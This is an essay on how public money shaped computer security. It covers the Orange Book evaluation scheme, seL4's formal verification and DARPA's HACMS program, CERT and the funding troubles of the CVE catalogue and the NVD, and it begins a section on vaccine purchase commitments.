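A company submitted a product for a particular class, along with a user's guide, an administrator's manual, test records and a design description. A team from the government and federally funded research centres then examined the product and decided whether it met the requirements. If it did, the Center added it to the Evaluated Products List, where purchasers could look up its class.

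A 1982 draft of the criteria named IBM's RACF security software as an example of C2, but the Center rated it C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed the lower rating to RACF's lack of a control on leftover data. IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the system too much. ACF2, a competing product, included it and received a C2 rating.

Other disputes were about what the words meant. The Orange Book required access controls on "named objects", a phrase its authors understood from years of working together, but the evaluators were different people. Evaluators and vendors used an online forum to argue over questions such as whether the phrase covered the channels through which running programs pass messages to each other. The forum accumulated more than 2,500 entries, including one from 1988 that defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant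 to system security".

By the mid-1980s, evaluators were also demanding detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little such documentation at those levels. They argued that they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to judge them. Companies hired people to write the documents, which their own developers did not use.

### "C2 by '92"

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Honeywell's Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher. The Center had meanwhile adopted a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92". The slogan was based on a 1987 rule from NTISSC, a federal committee on information security. Its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* gave executive agencies and their contractors five years to provide C2 protection on any shared system whose users did not all have the same right to see its classified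 or sensitive information.

The policy had a generous exceptions clause. An agency could exempt a system if stronger security would cost too much, be technically unsound or delay its work. The agency's own approving official granted the exemption after writing down the reasons and the alternative remedies. The policy did not require agencies to report exemptions to a central body. It also called for the protections described in the Orange Book but did not require the Center to have evaluated the product.

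Agencies' compliance is therefore easier to judge from the products on sale than from the agencies' own records. Lipner thinks the policy worked "by default". Most large companies had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so an agency could hardly avoid buying one. Many evaluations, however, came after the July 1992 deadline. The Center had completed 30 evaluations across all classes by the end of 1992, and it completed another 28 in 1994 and 1995 alone. The final count was one evaluation at C1, 32 at C2, 28 at B1, six at B2, five at B3 and four at A1, including repeat evaluations of new versions.

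Buying a C2 product did not guarantee C2 protection either. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that in 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to computers with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled.

### Digital Equipment's VAX kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which made the VAX line of minicomputers, tried to build an A1 system that ordinary customers could use. The design by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, used a virtual-machine monitor, a layer of software that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine could run one of DEC's usual operating systems, VMS or ULTRIX-32, with its existing applications, so customers did not have to give up their software as they did with many secure systems. A customer could keep Secret work on one virtual machine and Top Secret work on another,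 and the kernel would control what passed between them.

DEC conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but full testing at outside sites began only in late 1989. The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, a lot for code that people were supposed to be able to analyse completely. The formal specification needed for the A1 proof would have exceeded 12,000 lines, and the team never finished it. The developers were still confident the kernel could earn an A1 rating and considered the field test highly successful.

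DEC cancelled its VAX security kernel in 1990. Lipner, who managed the group, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that shipping the kernel would have meant "living with an unprofitable offering". The VAX model it was designed for had become slow and expensive compared with DEC's newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and potential users complained. Many customers had by then moved from shared computers to individual workstations. DEC had plans to deal with these problems but did not expect sales to cover the cost of the work. Export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems would also probably have obstructed sales, even to close NATO allies. Some of Lipner's colleagues still believed there were enough customers.

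Other companies' experience suggests that Lipner's caution was reasonable. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP, the first system to achieve A1, and never broke even on it. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, so the company dropped the extra proof work. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to Walker's security consultancy instead of continuing to market it.

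### Why so few agencies bought them

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Designing a highly secure system and getting it through evaluation took years, so the product was expensive and out of date when it reached the market. Agencies chose cheaper, newer products, and low sales raised the cost per unit further. If high assurance added $10M to a product's development cost, a company would have to recover about $333,000 per unit if it sold 30 units, but only $3,300 if it sold 3,000.

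The delays were long by the computer industry's standards. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, entered development in 1984 and received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who worked on secure systems, complained that a vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time an evaluation ended.

Agencies also failed to insist on the security they had asked for. One person who spoke to MacKenzie and Pottinger recalled that agencies issued requests for proposals that implied strong security, then waived or weakened the requirement. A company that had spent years developing a B3 or A1 system could therefore lose the sale to a competitor that had not.

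Lipner puts more weight on a lack of demand for the product itself. In his view, the government was too small a part of the market to change how companies built computers, and neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes the Orange Book required. Banks worried more about someone altering an account than about someone reading it, and they had no equivalent of Secret and Top Secret clearances. Lipner has a personal stake in the question because he cancelled the VAX kernel, but he had also helped review the Orange Book before publication.

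The B1 products offer a partial test of the two explanations. Companies completed 28 evaluations at that level, so commercial customers could buy evaluated products with labels and mandatory rules, but they did not use those features. Faster evaluations would not have changed that. But the B1 products are weak evidence about demand for high assurance, because the Orange Book bundled assurance with military features. Critics in Europe pointed out that it did not provide for a simple device with few functions and very strong evidence that they worked. Such a device would have been cheaper to prove correct, and a bank might have had a use for it.

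Networks also weakened the case for the criteria. Schaefer, who helped write them, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that their classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. Blacker's designers had to work out which parts of a network counted as users and which as files. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, an account of a later secure-computing project, mainly blames this change in technology. It credits the Center with numerous high-assurance systems but says none could cope with the Internet and the spread of cheap Windows workstations, whose savings even the national security agencies found hard to resist.

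A binding order for several thousand A1 computers might have made the VAX kernel commercially viable. It would also have given military offices slow machines without Ethernet while others were joining networks. The waivers hurt the companies that had invested in secure computers, but many of the officials who granted them probably had good reasons. A purchase commitment would have needed a specification that could change with the technology, but the Orange Book's classes stayed fixed.

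### Were the certified products more secure?

Evaluation at the lower levels probably did not make products much more secure. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial products, and Lipner says it became evident that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He gives no count of flaws, and a successor scheme was replacing the Orange Book at the time, so the comparison does not clearly test either scheme. It does fit what C2 required, since an access rule and a log-in screen can both work as specified while a programming error elsewhere lets an attacker bypass them.

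The higher Orange Book classes may have done better. Karger and Schell (2002) argue in *Thirty Years Later* that Multics, which later earned a B2 rating, was more secure than other systems of the 1970s and even those of 2002, though they also report that an early assessment found significant vulnerabilities. Both men had spent much of their careers on this kind of system, and Roger Schell had been the Center's deputy director. Because so few high-assurance systems were in use, attackers had little reason to study them, so an absence of known breaches would be weaker evidence of security than it would be for Windows.

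The Common Criteria succeeded the Orange Book. The Center had evaluated only American companies' products, so European governments had created their own criteria, and a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through evaluation twice. In the late 1990s, governments agreed on the Common Criteria as an international standard, which largely followed the European approach of specifying features and assurance separately. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post for the Orange Book's thirtieth anniversary, calls the old preset packages both a strength and a problem. One of the people behind the Orange Book objected to dropping them, warning that buyers who could pick whatever they liked would get hurt.

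By 2015, 17 countries ran evaluations under the Common Criteria and nine more accepted the results. The first evaluations, like those under the Orange Book, involved extensive design documents and frequent rulings on what the requirements meant. Members eventually decided that these detailed examinations brought no benefit and moved to narrower tests of specific features. In 2014 the American scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been the Center's main work, did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

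### What remained

Log-ins for each user, access controls and audit records became standard in commercial operating systems. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway, which is the question of additionality. Companies had their own reason to add them, since any business with a shared computer needs to keep its employees out of each other's files. The case for additionality is stronger for mandatory access rules, because ordinary customers did not ask for them. These rules survive in Oracle's Trusted Solaris and Red Hat's SE Linux, though Lipner doubts many people use them outside specialised national security work. A descendant of SCOMP was still on sale in 2014.

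Lipner weighs these benefits against the research effort that went into formal models of mandatory security and the staff time that companies spent on unwanted documents, and judges that the benefits did not justify them. But some of the research had other uses. Defence agencies kept paying for machine-checked proof of software after the market for A1 systems had failed, and DEC's engineers drew on the cancelled VAX kernel when designing virtual-machine support into the company's Alpha processor.

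People trained in this work later applied it elsewhere. Schell led companies that built high-assurance systems, according to a Charles Babbage Institute (2012) oral history. Lipner joined Microsoft, where he created the Security Development Lifecycle, the company's process for building secure software.

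## Defence funding for mathematically verified software

The market for A1 computers failed, but researchers kept trying to prove software correct, mostly at public expense. In 2009 a group at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian research centre, proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as specified. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later paid engineers to put seL4 into a helicopter and hackers to attack it. Public money almost certainly funded work here that companies would not have done. But that work took more than a decade to reach products, and in 2021 Australia nearly lost the people who understood it.

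### What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show how software behaves on every input, whereas testing, the usual method, shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried. Formal verification requires a precise specification of what the program should do and a proof that the program always meets it. Such proofs are too long for people to check reliably, so a computer checks every step.

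Suppose a program sorts a list of names, and its specification says that the output must be in alphabetical order. A proof that the program meets this specification would cover every possible list, including ones nobody thought to test. But a useless program that always returns an empty list could also be proved to meet it, because whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same names.

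The method behind seL4 is refinement, which Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe in detail. They treat the specification and the program as two machines that move from state to state, with a relation R that says which states correspond. The proof starts from corresponding states and has to show that

if the program can move from s to s′, and R(σ, s) holds, then the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds

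Here s and s′ are states of the program, and σ and σ′ are states of the specification. If this holds for every move, the program can never do anything that the specification forbids. The researchers proved it once between the specification and a detailed design, and again between that design and the C code. Class A1 of the Orange Book had required a proof only about the specification.

### A kernel of 8,700 lines

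The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so one error there can undo every other protection. Mainstream systems have tens of millions of lines of code. seL4 is a microkernel, which mainly keeps programs apart and controls which of them may communicate, leaving file systems and device drivers to ordinary programs.

Klein and colleagues spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel, which had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. The proof took about 20 more person-years and was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the researchers estimated that a similar kernel would need six person-years of proof work.

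They compared this with an industry rule of thumb that high-level Common Criteria certification costs $10,000 per line of code, or $87M for seL4. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a later paper on an operating system built around seL4, puts the kernel's actual cost at about $350 per line, or roughly $3M. That figure covers only about 12 person-years, and both estimates come from people who worked on seL4. Even if the actual cost were three times as high, it would still be far below $87M.

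Larger systems are another matter. The effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would turn the 11 person-years of proof work specific to seL4 into about 1,100. If engineers can split a system into k equal parts and verify each separately, the effort falls from n² to

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

Gernot Heiser, who founded the group, calls this saving highly optimistic because the parts together need a longer specification than the whole did. Heiser (2026) explains the calculation in *seL4*. A microkernel is also hard to split because its functions depend on each other.

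### Where the proof stops

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware were all correct. A later proof removed the need to trust the compiler. The proofs still cover only one processor core. They also cannot rule out leaks through timing, which the Orange Book's designers also failed to eliminate. If radiation or tampering makes a chip misbehave, the proofs' guarantees no longer hold.

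The specification can also be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the kernel has precisely the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the code and simpler to reason about. The group later proved that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability, but somebody still had to define those terms. ARIA, a British research agency, faces the same difficulty in its Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees for AI systems.

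Flaws still turn up in seL4, mostly in code or configurations that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a defect that could crash the kernel, but only in an unverified configuration. Researchers found several of the flaws listed in the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) while extending the proofs to new configurations. For the next release, developers audited code outside the proofs, and the Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting several of the problems.

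Independent evidence comes from CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. In 2011 a team that tested compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs in various compilers. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. The team then used six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code, without success. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, cite this result both as a reason for confidence in verified software and as a warning about assumptions.

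### The helicopter and the hackers

All three worked on DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. It aimed to produce vehicle software without the programming errors that remote attackers exploit. Academic researchers had recently taken control of a car remotely. According to Fisher and colleagues, the existence of seL4 and of CompCert, from the French public research institute INRIA, was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme.

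HACMS paired an open-source quadcopter, which every researcher could study, with Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. Only researchers with ties to Boeing could work on the helicopter. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. Other teams worked on ground vehicles.

DARPA also paid a "red team" of professional hackers to attack the vehicles before the work began and after each 18-month phase. The team received the source code and design documents, and had six weeks for each of the first three rounds. Physical attacks were not allowed.

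| Stage | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | Source code and documents | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle; the team took over the quadcopter in flight |
| Phase 1 | The same, against a rewritten quadcopter | No way in |
| Phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the Linux software on board the quadcopter and the helicopter | They could wreck the camera software but could not reach the flight controls |
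| Phase 3 | Malicious software from a disloyal mechanic or a tampered camera | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines. They proved that it was free of memory errors and that it would discard any message without valid credentials. Rewriting everything on a working helicopter was impractical, so in the second phase the engineers retrofitted the existing system. They put the security-critical code, including all communication with the ground, in one compartment and Linux with the camera software in another, and seL4 kept the two separate. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

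The first-phase result is weaker evidence for formal proof than it looks, because the original quadcopter had no security and ordinary programmers could also have made it check credentials. The second phase tested the kernel better, because the attackers already controlled one compartment and seL4 had to keep them out of the other. But Fisher and colleagues report no comparable attack on an unverified kernel that also separates programs, so it is hard to say how much the proof contributed. They also ran the programme they describe. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to steal the quadcopter. Nobody succeeded, but they had much less than six weeks to try.

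DARPA's managers hoped that military buyers would start requiring proofs of correctness in their contracts, and that suppliers would then use the same skills on products such as pacemakers. In a defence authorisation act, Congress only told the Pentagon to study tools for such proofs, a clause that Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, attributes to the programme's success. Neither the study nor the demand implied by the Orange Book gave suppliers a commitment to buy that they could borrow against.

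### Australia drops the group

NICTA became part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in 2015. In April 2021 several leaders of the verification work, including Andronick, left to start a company (Andronick, 2021, seL4 mailing list). The next month CSIRO said it would no longer maintain the group, and that its members would move to AI projects or leave. A spokesperson told iTnews, in *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*, that formal methods were a "mature area of technology" with good support elsewhere. Sadler reports in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* that CSIRO's chief executive later said he did not think an Australian spin-out was feasible and that the work did not fit the agency's focus on AI. Heiser replied on his blog, microkerneldude (2021), that seL4 was only a starting point and still needed research.

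The University of New South Wales (UNSW), where Heiser was a professor, paid for the next six months. The core team had already shrunk from 38 people in January 2020 to 26 in January 2021, and by January 2022 it had 22, nine of them new. In *The seL4 Foundation*, Heiser (2022) counts ten former members who still worked on seL4 elsewhere and ten whom the project had lost. He calls the episode a "near-death experience" and thinks the team would have scattered completely without UNSW's money.

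The group had prepared for such a loss by setting up the seL4 Foundation with several companies in April 2020. The Foundation coordinates development and supports users. The kernel is free to use, so the Foundation raises money by selling memberships. Its *Become a Member* page offers a guaranteed board seat for 100,000 Swiss francs a year, while ordinary members pay between 2,500 and 35,000 francs and jointly elect one representative. *Where is seL4 Heading?* (microkerneldude, 2021) reports that new members increased the Foundation's budget tenfold after CSIRO left. In Heiser's comparison of budgets for 2022, the Foundation still had only 4% of the total, while the UNSW group had 15% and an industry consortium that was still forming had 81%.

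Governments still pay for much of the research. In 2026 Heiser named Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, DARPA and Germany's cybersecurity research agency as funders of work to verify seL4 and the operating system his group is building on it. CSIRO was partly right that others would support the technology, but much of that support came from foreign governments, and it came too late to keep the team together.

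### Who uses seL4, and how long it took

The Chinese carmaker NIO began selling the ONVO L60, a car with an seL4-based system, in 2024 and has since added the system to other models. NIO reported that year that more than 600,000 of its vehicles ran its SkyOS software, but that figure includes versions without seL4. The Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists a voice system that air traffic controllers use to talk to pilots. Heiser (2026) writes in *OS Perspective of MCS Safety* that several countries' armed forces use a secure communication device built on the kernel. The full extent of seL4's use is unknown because some users keep their products secret, but *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* says that it is not widely deployed.

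Work on the seL4 kernel began in 2005. The first defence products using it shipped around 2018, about 13 years later, and the first cars in 2024, after 19 years. By comparison, the armed forces were buying integrated circuits within about four years of Kilby's demonstration. Part of the delay came from the kernel's lack of a file system, networking and drivers, which each user had to build or find someone else to build.

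Few people have had the skills to build products with verified software. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide, and Heiser writes that most successful seL4 products so far involved either its creators or several UNSW graduates. A large government order would have run into the same shortage. Ready-made operating systems based on seL4 have recently become available. Heiser expects them to reduce the need for such experts, but his group makes one of them, so he has an interest in their success.

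### Whether companies would have done it anyway

The proof itself seems to be the part of the work least likely to have happened without defence funding. Companies were already selling microkernels for aircraft and cars without such a proof, and several of those products have had critical vulnerabilities. Fisher and colleagues point out that society has traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws in their code, so a seller that paid for a proof would have borne the whole cost and saved little in damages. The other verified systems they list are nearly all research prototypes.

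HACMS is harder to judge, since seL4 already existed and anyone could download it from 2014, so Boeing might eventually have tried it without DARPA's money. But a manufacturer would have had little reason to pay hackers to attack its helicopter and then let the government publish the results. Those results persuaded DARPA itself, whose reaction, Fisher told Quanta Magazine (2016), was "oh my goodness, we can actually use this technology in systems we care about".

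Much of the benefit went abroad, including to the US armed forces and a Chinese carmaker. Because of such spillovers, governments have good reason to fund the work jointly, but an Australian agency with a fixed budget had little incentive to keep funding it alone.

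## CERT and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities

Since 1999 the United States has paid for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue of software flaws that security teams all over the world use for free. As with Australia's funding of seL4, much of the benefit goes abroad. In April 2025 CVE came within a day of losing its funding. A second federal database, which adds the details that make CVE entries useful, had already fallen badly behind. Publicly funded services of this kind began as a response to a computer worm.

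### The Morris worm and CERT

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers across the internet. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015), when the whole network had about 60,000, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Nobody had the job of dealing with such an attack. An informal network of users and administrators brought it under control, according to the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991). Two DARPA officials, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, helped them check and distribute fixes.

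The two officials then wrote to the head of DARPA recommending a "National Computer Infection Action Team" with staff on duty around the clock, according to Communications of the ACM. Twelve days after the worm, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to set up the team there. DARPA could probably act this fast because the institute already existed and had defence money.

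DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) in December 1988 (DARPA, 1988). Its Coordination Center would serve researchers on the internet and act as a prototype for teams serving other groups of computer users. DARPA expected two agencies to lead the creation of those teams: the National Computer Security Center, which ran the Orange Book evaluations, and NIST, the US standards agency that now also houses the government's AI testing centre.

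CERT took reports of software flaws, passed them to the companies concerned and published warnings with instructions for fixing them. No software company had much reason to do this for the whole industry. Suppose five companies sell versions of the same mail program and a researcher finds a hole in it. The first company to publish a fix protects its own customers, but attackers can study the fix to learn how to break into computers running the other four versions. Somebody has to persuade all five to publish at the same time. CERT was better placed to do this than a software company, because companies don't want to tell a rival about their flaws and CERT had no product to sell.

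In 1990 response teams formed an international forum, FIRST, to exchange warnings. By 1991 several American teams besides CERT were offering a 24-hour service. Germany and Australia had teams by 1993 and Japan by 1996, and many of the new teams copied CERT's name and methods. Each country funded its own team.

### How a flaw gets its number

In the 1990s the makers of security tools each had their own names for flaws, so a customer with two tools could not easily tell whether they were warning about the same problem. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, created CVE in 1999 to give every publicly known flaw one identifier. A flaw now goes through four steps:

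1. **Discovery.** Someone finds the flaw and reports it, usually in private, to the company that makes the software.
2. **Assignment.** A CVE Numbering Authority gives it an identifier made up of the year and a serial number. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency that pays for the programme, counted more than 460 of these authorities. Many are software companies that number the flaws in their own products.
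3. **Publication.** The authority publishes a short record on the CVE List, ideally once a fix is ready.
4. **Enrichment.** NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies the record automatically within about an hour, and its analysts then add information that users need to act on it.

CVE-2017-0144, for example, is a flaw in Windows file sharing that the WannaCry ransomware used in 2017 to lock computers in British hospitals and elsewhere. With that number, hospital staff could tell that Microsoft's bulletin, the hospital's scanning tool and the government's warning all referred to the same flaw.

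The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes how analysts add to the records by classifying the type of mistake, scoring its severity, collecting references, and listing the affected products and versions in a format computers can read. The product list takes the most time, and it lets a hospital's scanner compare thousands of installed programs with the database without anyone reading the records.

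The severity scores depend partly on the judgment of the person assigning them. When the inspectors had pairs of their own cybersecurity specialists rate 69 flaws independently, the pairs gave identical detailed ratings for only eight. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score, so the test may overstate how much the official scores vary.

### Why charging for the number would damage it

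If n organisations all use different names for the same flaws, they need a translation table for every pair of organisations, or n(n − 1)/2 tables. With a common list, each organisation needs only one table, from its own names to the common ones. For 20 organisations, that means 20 tables instead of 190.

A common identifier is therefore worth more to each user when more people use it. If each of n users gains v from every other user, then

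total value = v × n × (n − 1)

Suppose 1,000 organisations use the catalogue and v is $10 a year, making the catalogue worth about $10M a year. If a fee drove away 200 of them, its value would fall by more than a third, to about $6.4M. The organisations that paid would be worse off even before counting the fee, because they would have fewer others to share the numbers with. The fee would also save almost no money, since serving one more reader costs almost nothing. Charging to assign numbers could do even more harm, because some people who find flaws would stop reporting them.

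In practice, some users matter more than others. Losing a large software company that publishes thousands of records would do far more harm than losing a small firm that only reads them.

Enrichment is closer to an ordinary product, because a company can sell severity scores and product lists to its own customers without making anyone else's less useful. Several companies do. The case for publicly funding the NVD is that thousands of organisations would otherwise repeat the same analysis or go without it. The database cost roughly $7.6M in fiscal year 2023, judging by the inspectors' figures, and NIST reported about 300,000 users in a single month in 2026. If each of those users saved about $25 a year, the total would cover a budget of that size.

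### How the database fell behind

The NVD generally kept up with new flaws until February 2024, when NIST's contract for analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. The contract was open only to small businesses, and a larger company had bought the contractor in January 2021. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that the contractor could not compete for the renewal, but they did not have a new contract in place until May 2024.

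Money ran short at the same time. CISA had given the database nearly $3.8M in fiscal year 2023, about half its funding, and did not renew the payment for 2024. The division's head was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities. NIST's leaders moved money to the database more than a month after enrichment stopped.

NIST then announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The inspectors calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but the NVD never processed more than 5,000 in one. Its new analysts were not fully trained until November. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

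CISA had started its own enrichment service in May 2024, using the same contractor. NIST did not use CISA's data until March 2025 because NIST's system would have shown the work as its own. The inspectors found at least 21,000 cases in which both agencies had done the same task for the same flaw, which cost NIST about $200,000. Delay was a more serious problem than this waste. The inspectors checked 226 flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and NIST had taken longer than one weekday to add the details for 34% of them. The inspectors chose that deadline themselves, but federal agencies had only two weeks to fix such flaws.

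NIST accepted all of the recommendations but called the report unfair. It argued that the law requires it to score flaws in open-source software, that CISA had duplicated NIST's legal mandate, and that the backlog coincided with a surge in flaws as the use of AI grew. The last point has some merit, since there were about 3.6 times as many submissions in 2025 as in 2020. But the surge does not explain why enrichment nearly stopped in one particular month.

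In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to add its own analysis to every entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are already exploiting and flaws in critical software, as SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* reports. Users of less prominent software have to do the analysis themselves or buy it.

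### The contract crisis of April 2025

CISA paid MITRE for CVE under a separate contract. In a letter that appeared online on 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum told the CVE Board, the volunteers who guide the programme, that the contract would expire the next day, Government Technology reported. He expected an interruption to weaken national vulnerability databases, responses to attacks and critical infrastructure, according to Tweakers' *Beheer van CVE-bugs komt in gevaar door verlopen contract met Mitre Corporation*. The government had not explained why it was letting the contract end, though it was cancelling many others at the time.

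That night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it for 11 months, to 16 March 2026. The Record found in federal documents that the contract was worth $57.8M. CISA could have prevented the alarm by using the option earlier.

The CVE program did not face another crisis in March 2026. According to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*, CISA says it will keep paying MITRE, but even the CVE Board has not seen the terms of the new contract. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how secure the funding is.

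The number of recorded flaws keeps growing, partly because AI tools make them easier to find. The inspectors had projected more than 60,000 for 2026, and the count passed 67,000 by mid-September. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* cites a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year. It also quotes a consultant who says AI produces more credible-looking reports that people have to check.

CISA responded in September with a plan to improve the quality of the records. Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) were sympathetic but doubtful. Tom Alrich, who works on standards for naming software, said the plan ignored the growing share of records without a machine-readable name for the affected software. NIST's analysts used to supply that name for nearly every flaw but now do so for far fewer. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said CISA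 could already measure much of what it promised to improve but was not publishing the figures. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee CISA's work on tracking flaws, was leaving.

### The alternatives that appeared

Within a day of Barsoum's letter, a group of CVE Board members launched the CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to keep the programme stable and independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). In *CISA vision for the CVE program*, Alrich (2025) claimed that backers around the world, including some governments, had committed enough money to pay for MITRE's whole contract. If he is right, the fear that nobody else would pay is overdone. But the claim seems to rest on his word alone, and backers can pledge money to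 an organisation that does not yet run the catalogue more easily than they can pay every year.

The European Union's own vulnerability database is mainly an alternative to the NVD. It builds on CVE identifiers, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out, so it would also suffer if new identifiers stopped being issued. European governments can now get their analysis from a European source, but they still depend on an American contract for the identifiers.

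### Who should pay for the catalogue

Some members of Congress want to write CVE into law. Their proposed amendment to the 2027 defence authorisation bill would put CISA formally in charge, create a board of up to 15 members, and let the programme keep unspent money beyond the end of the year. Congress would still have to fund the programme through a separate appropriation. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the House had not voted on the amendment by August 2026, and that CISA officials were warning that detailed rules could stop the programme from adapting. The Orange Book's fixed classes are a reason to take that warning seriously.

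A bigger danger is that other countries would leave the catalogue. Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member who once ran CISA's vulnerability response section, worries in an article for runZero that explicit American control could push them to create their own numbering systems. The catalogue would then lose the common language that makes it valuable. He likes much of the amendment, though, and notes that other countries willingly cooperate with NASA and the US weather agency. Steady funding would also not fix bad management, since NIST had more than a year's warning that it needed a new contractor.

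Industry could pay instead, and in a sense it already does, because companies that act as numbering authorities do the work at their own expense. CISA objects that private organisations have conflicts of interest and would put shareholders ahead of national security. A software company might want fewer or milder records about its own products, but many companies already assign numbers to flaws in their own products, so the conflict exists whoever pays MITRE. CISA also has a stake in the outcome, since it would lose control of the programme.

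Free-riding seems the more serious difficulty, since a company can use the catalogue whether or not it contributes. Volunteers started the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database in the early 2000s. It closed in 2016, and its organisers blamed a lack of industry support. But companies also had a free government-funded catalogue, so they may have had less reason to support the volunteer database than they would have to rescue CVE.

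The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a new global catalogue funded by governments, philanthropies and industry. A body that includes other governments would run it. The catalogue would assign the identifiers, while each country or region would pay for its own enrichment. This division makes economic sense because countries benefit from sharing one set of identifiers but can analyse flaws separately without much harm to each other.

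Governments can be unreliable managers of such a catalogue, though, because their spies use undisclosed flaws. The United States has this conflict too, since Microsoft said in 2017 that WannaCry's method of attack came from code stolen from the US National Security Agency. But a body with many governments on its board would have more members with secrets to protect. Contributors could also withdraw their funding. Two federal agencies funded the NVD, and it lost half its money when CISA stopped paying. With ten equal contributors, losing one would cut funding by only a tenth, but the ten would first have to agree on their shares, and the United States would have to give up control of the programme, which CISA has said it has the mandate to lead.

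## Purchase commitments for vaccines and biodefence

The companies that built secure computers to Orange Book standards had no promise that any agency would buy them. In the 2000s, governments made such promises for two vaccines. One commitment, worth $1.5 billion, helped bring a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, to more than 150 million children in poor countries. The other offered $877.5 million for a new anthrax vaccine but produced no usable doses.

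### Why a company may refuse to develop a vaccine

Suppose a vaccine costs $300M to develop, including a factory, and then $1 a dose to make. Its only buyer wants 100 million doses and values each at $5. The vaccine is worth having, since it would bring $500M of benefit for $400M. But once the company has spent the $300M, it cannot get the money back, and the buyer knows that the company would gain from selling at any price above $1. If the two sides split the difference between $1 and $5, the price will be $3. The company will then earn $200M over its production costs and lose $100M overall, so it will not develop the vaccine if it foresees this outcome.

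Economists call this the hold-up problem. The company will invest only if

b × (v − c) × q ≥ I

where v is the value of a dose to the buyer, c is the cost of making it, q is the number of doses, I is the investment, and b is the share of the gain that the company can keep when it bargains. In the example, b would have to be at least three quarters. A health ministry that buys for a whole country, with voters demanding cheap medicine, will rarely leave a company that much.

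An advance market commitment fixes the terms before the company invests. If the buyer commits to paying $4.50 a dose, the company and the buyer each gain $50M. Once the company has invested, the buyer will want to push the price down to $3, so the commitment must be binding.

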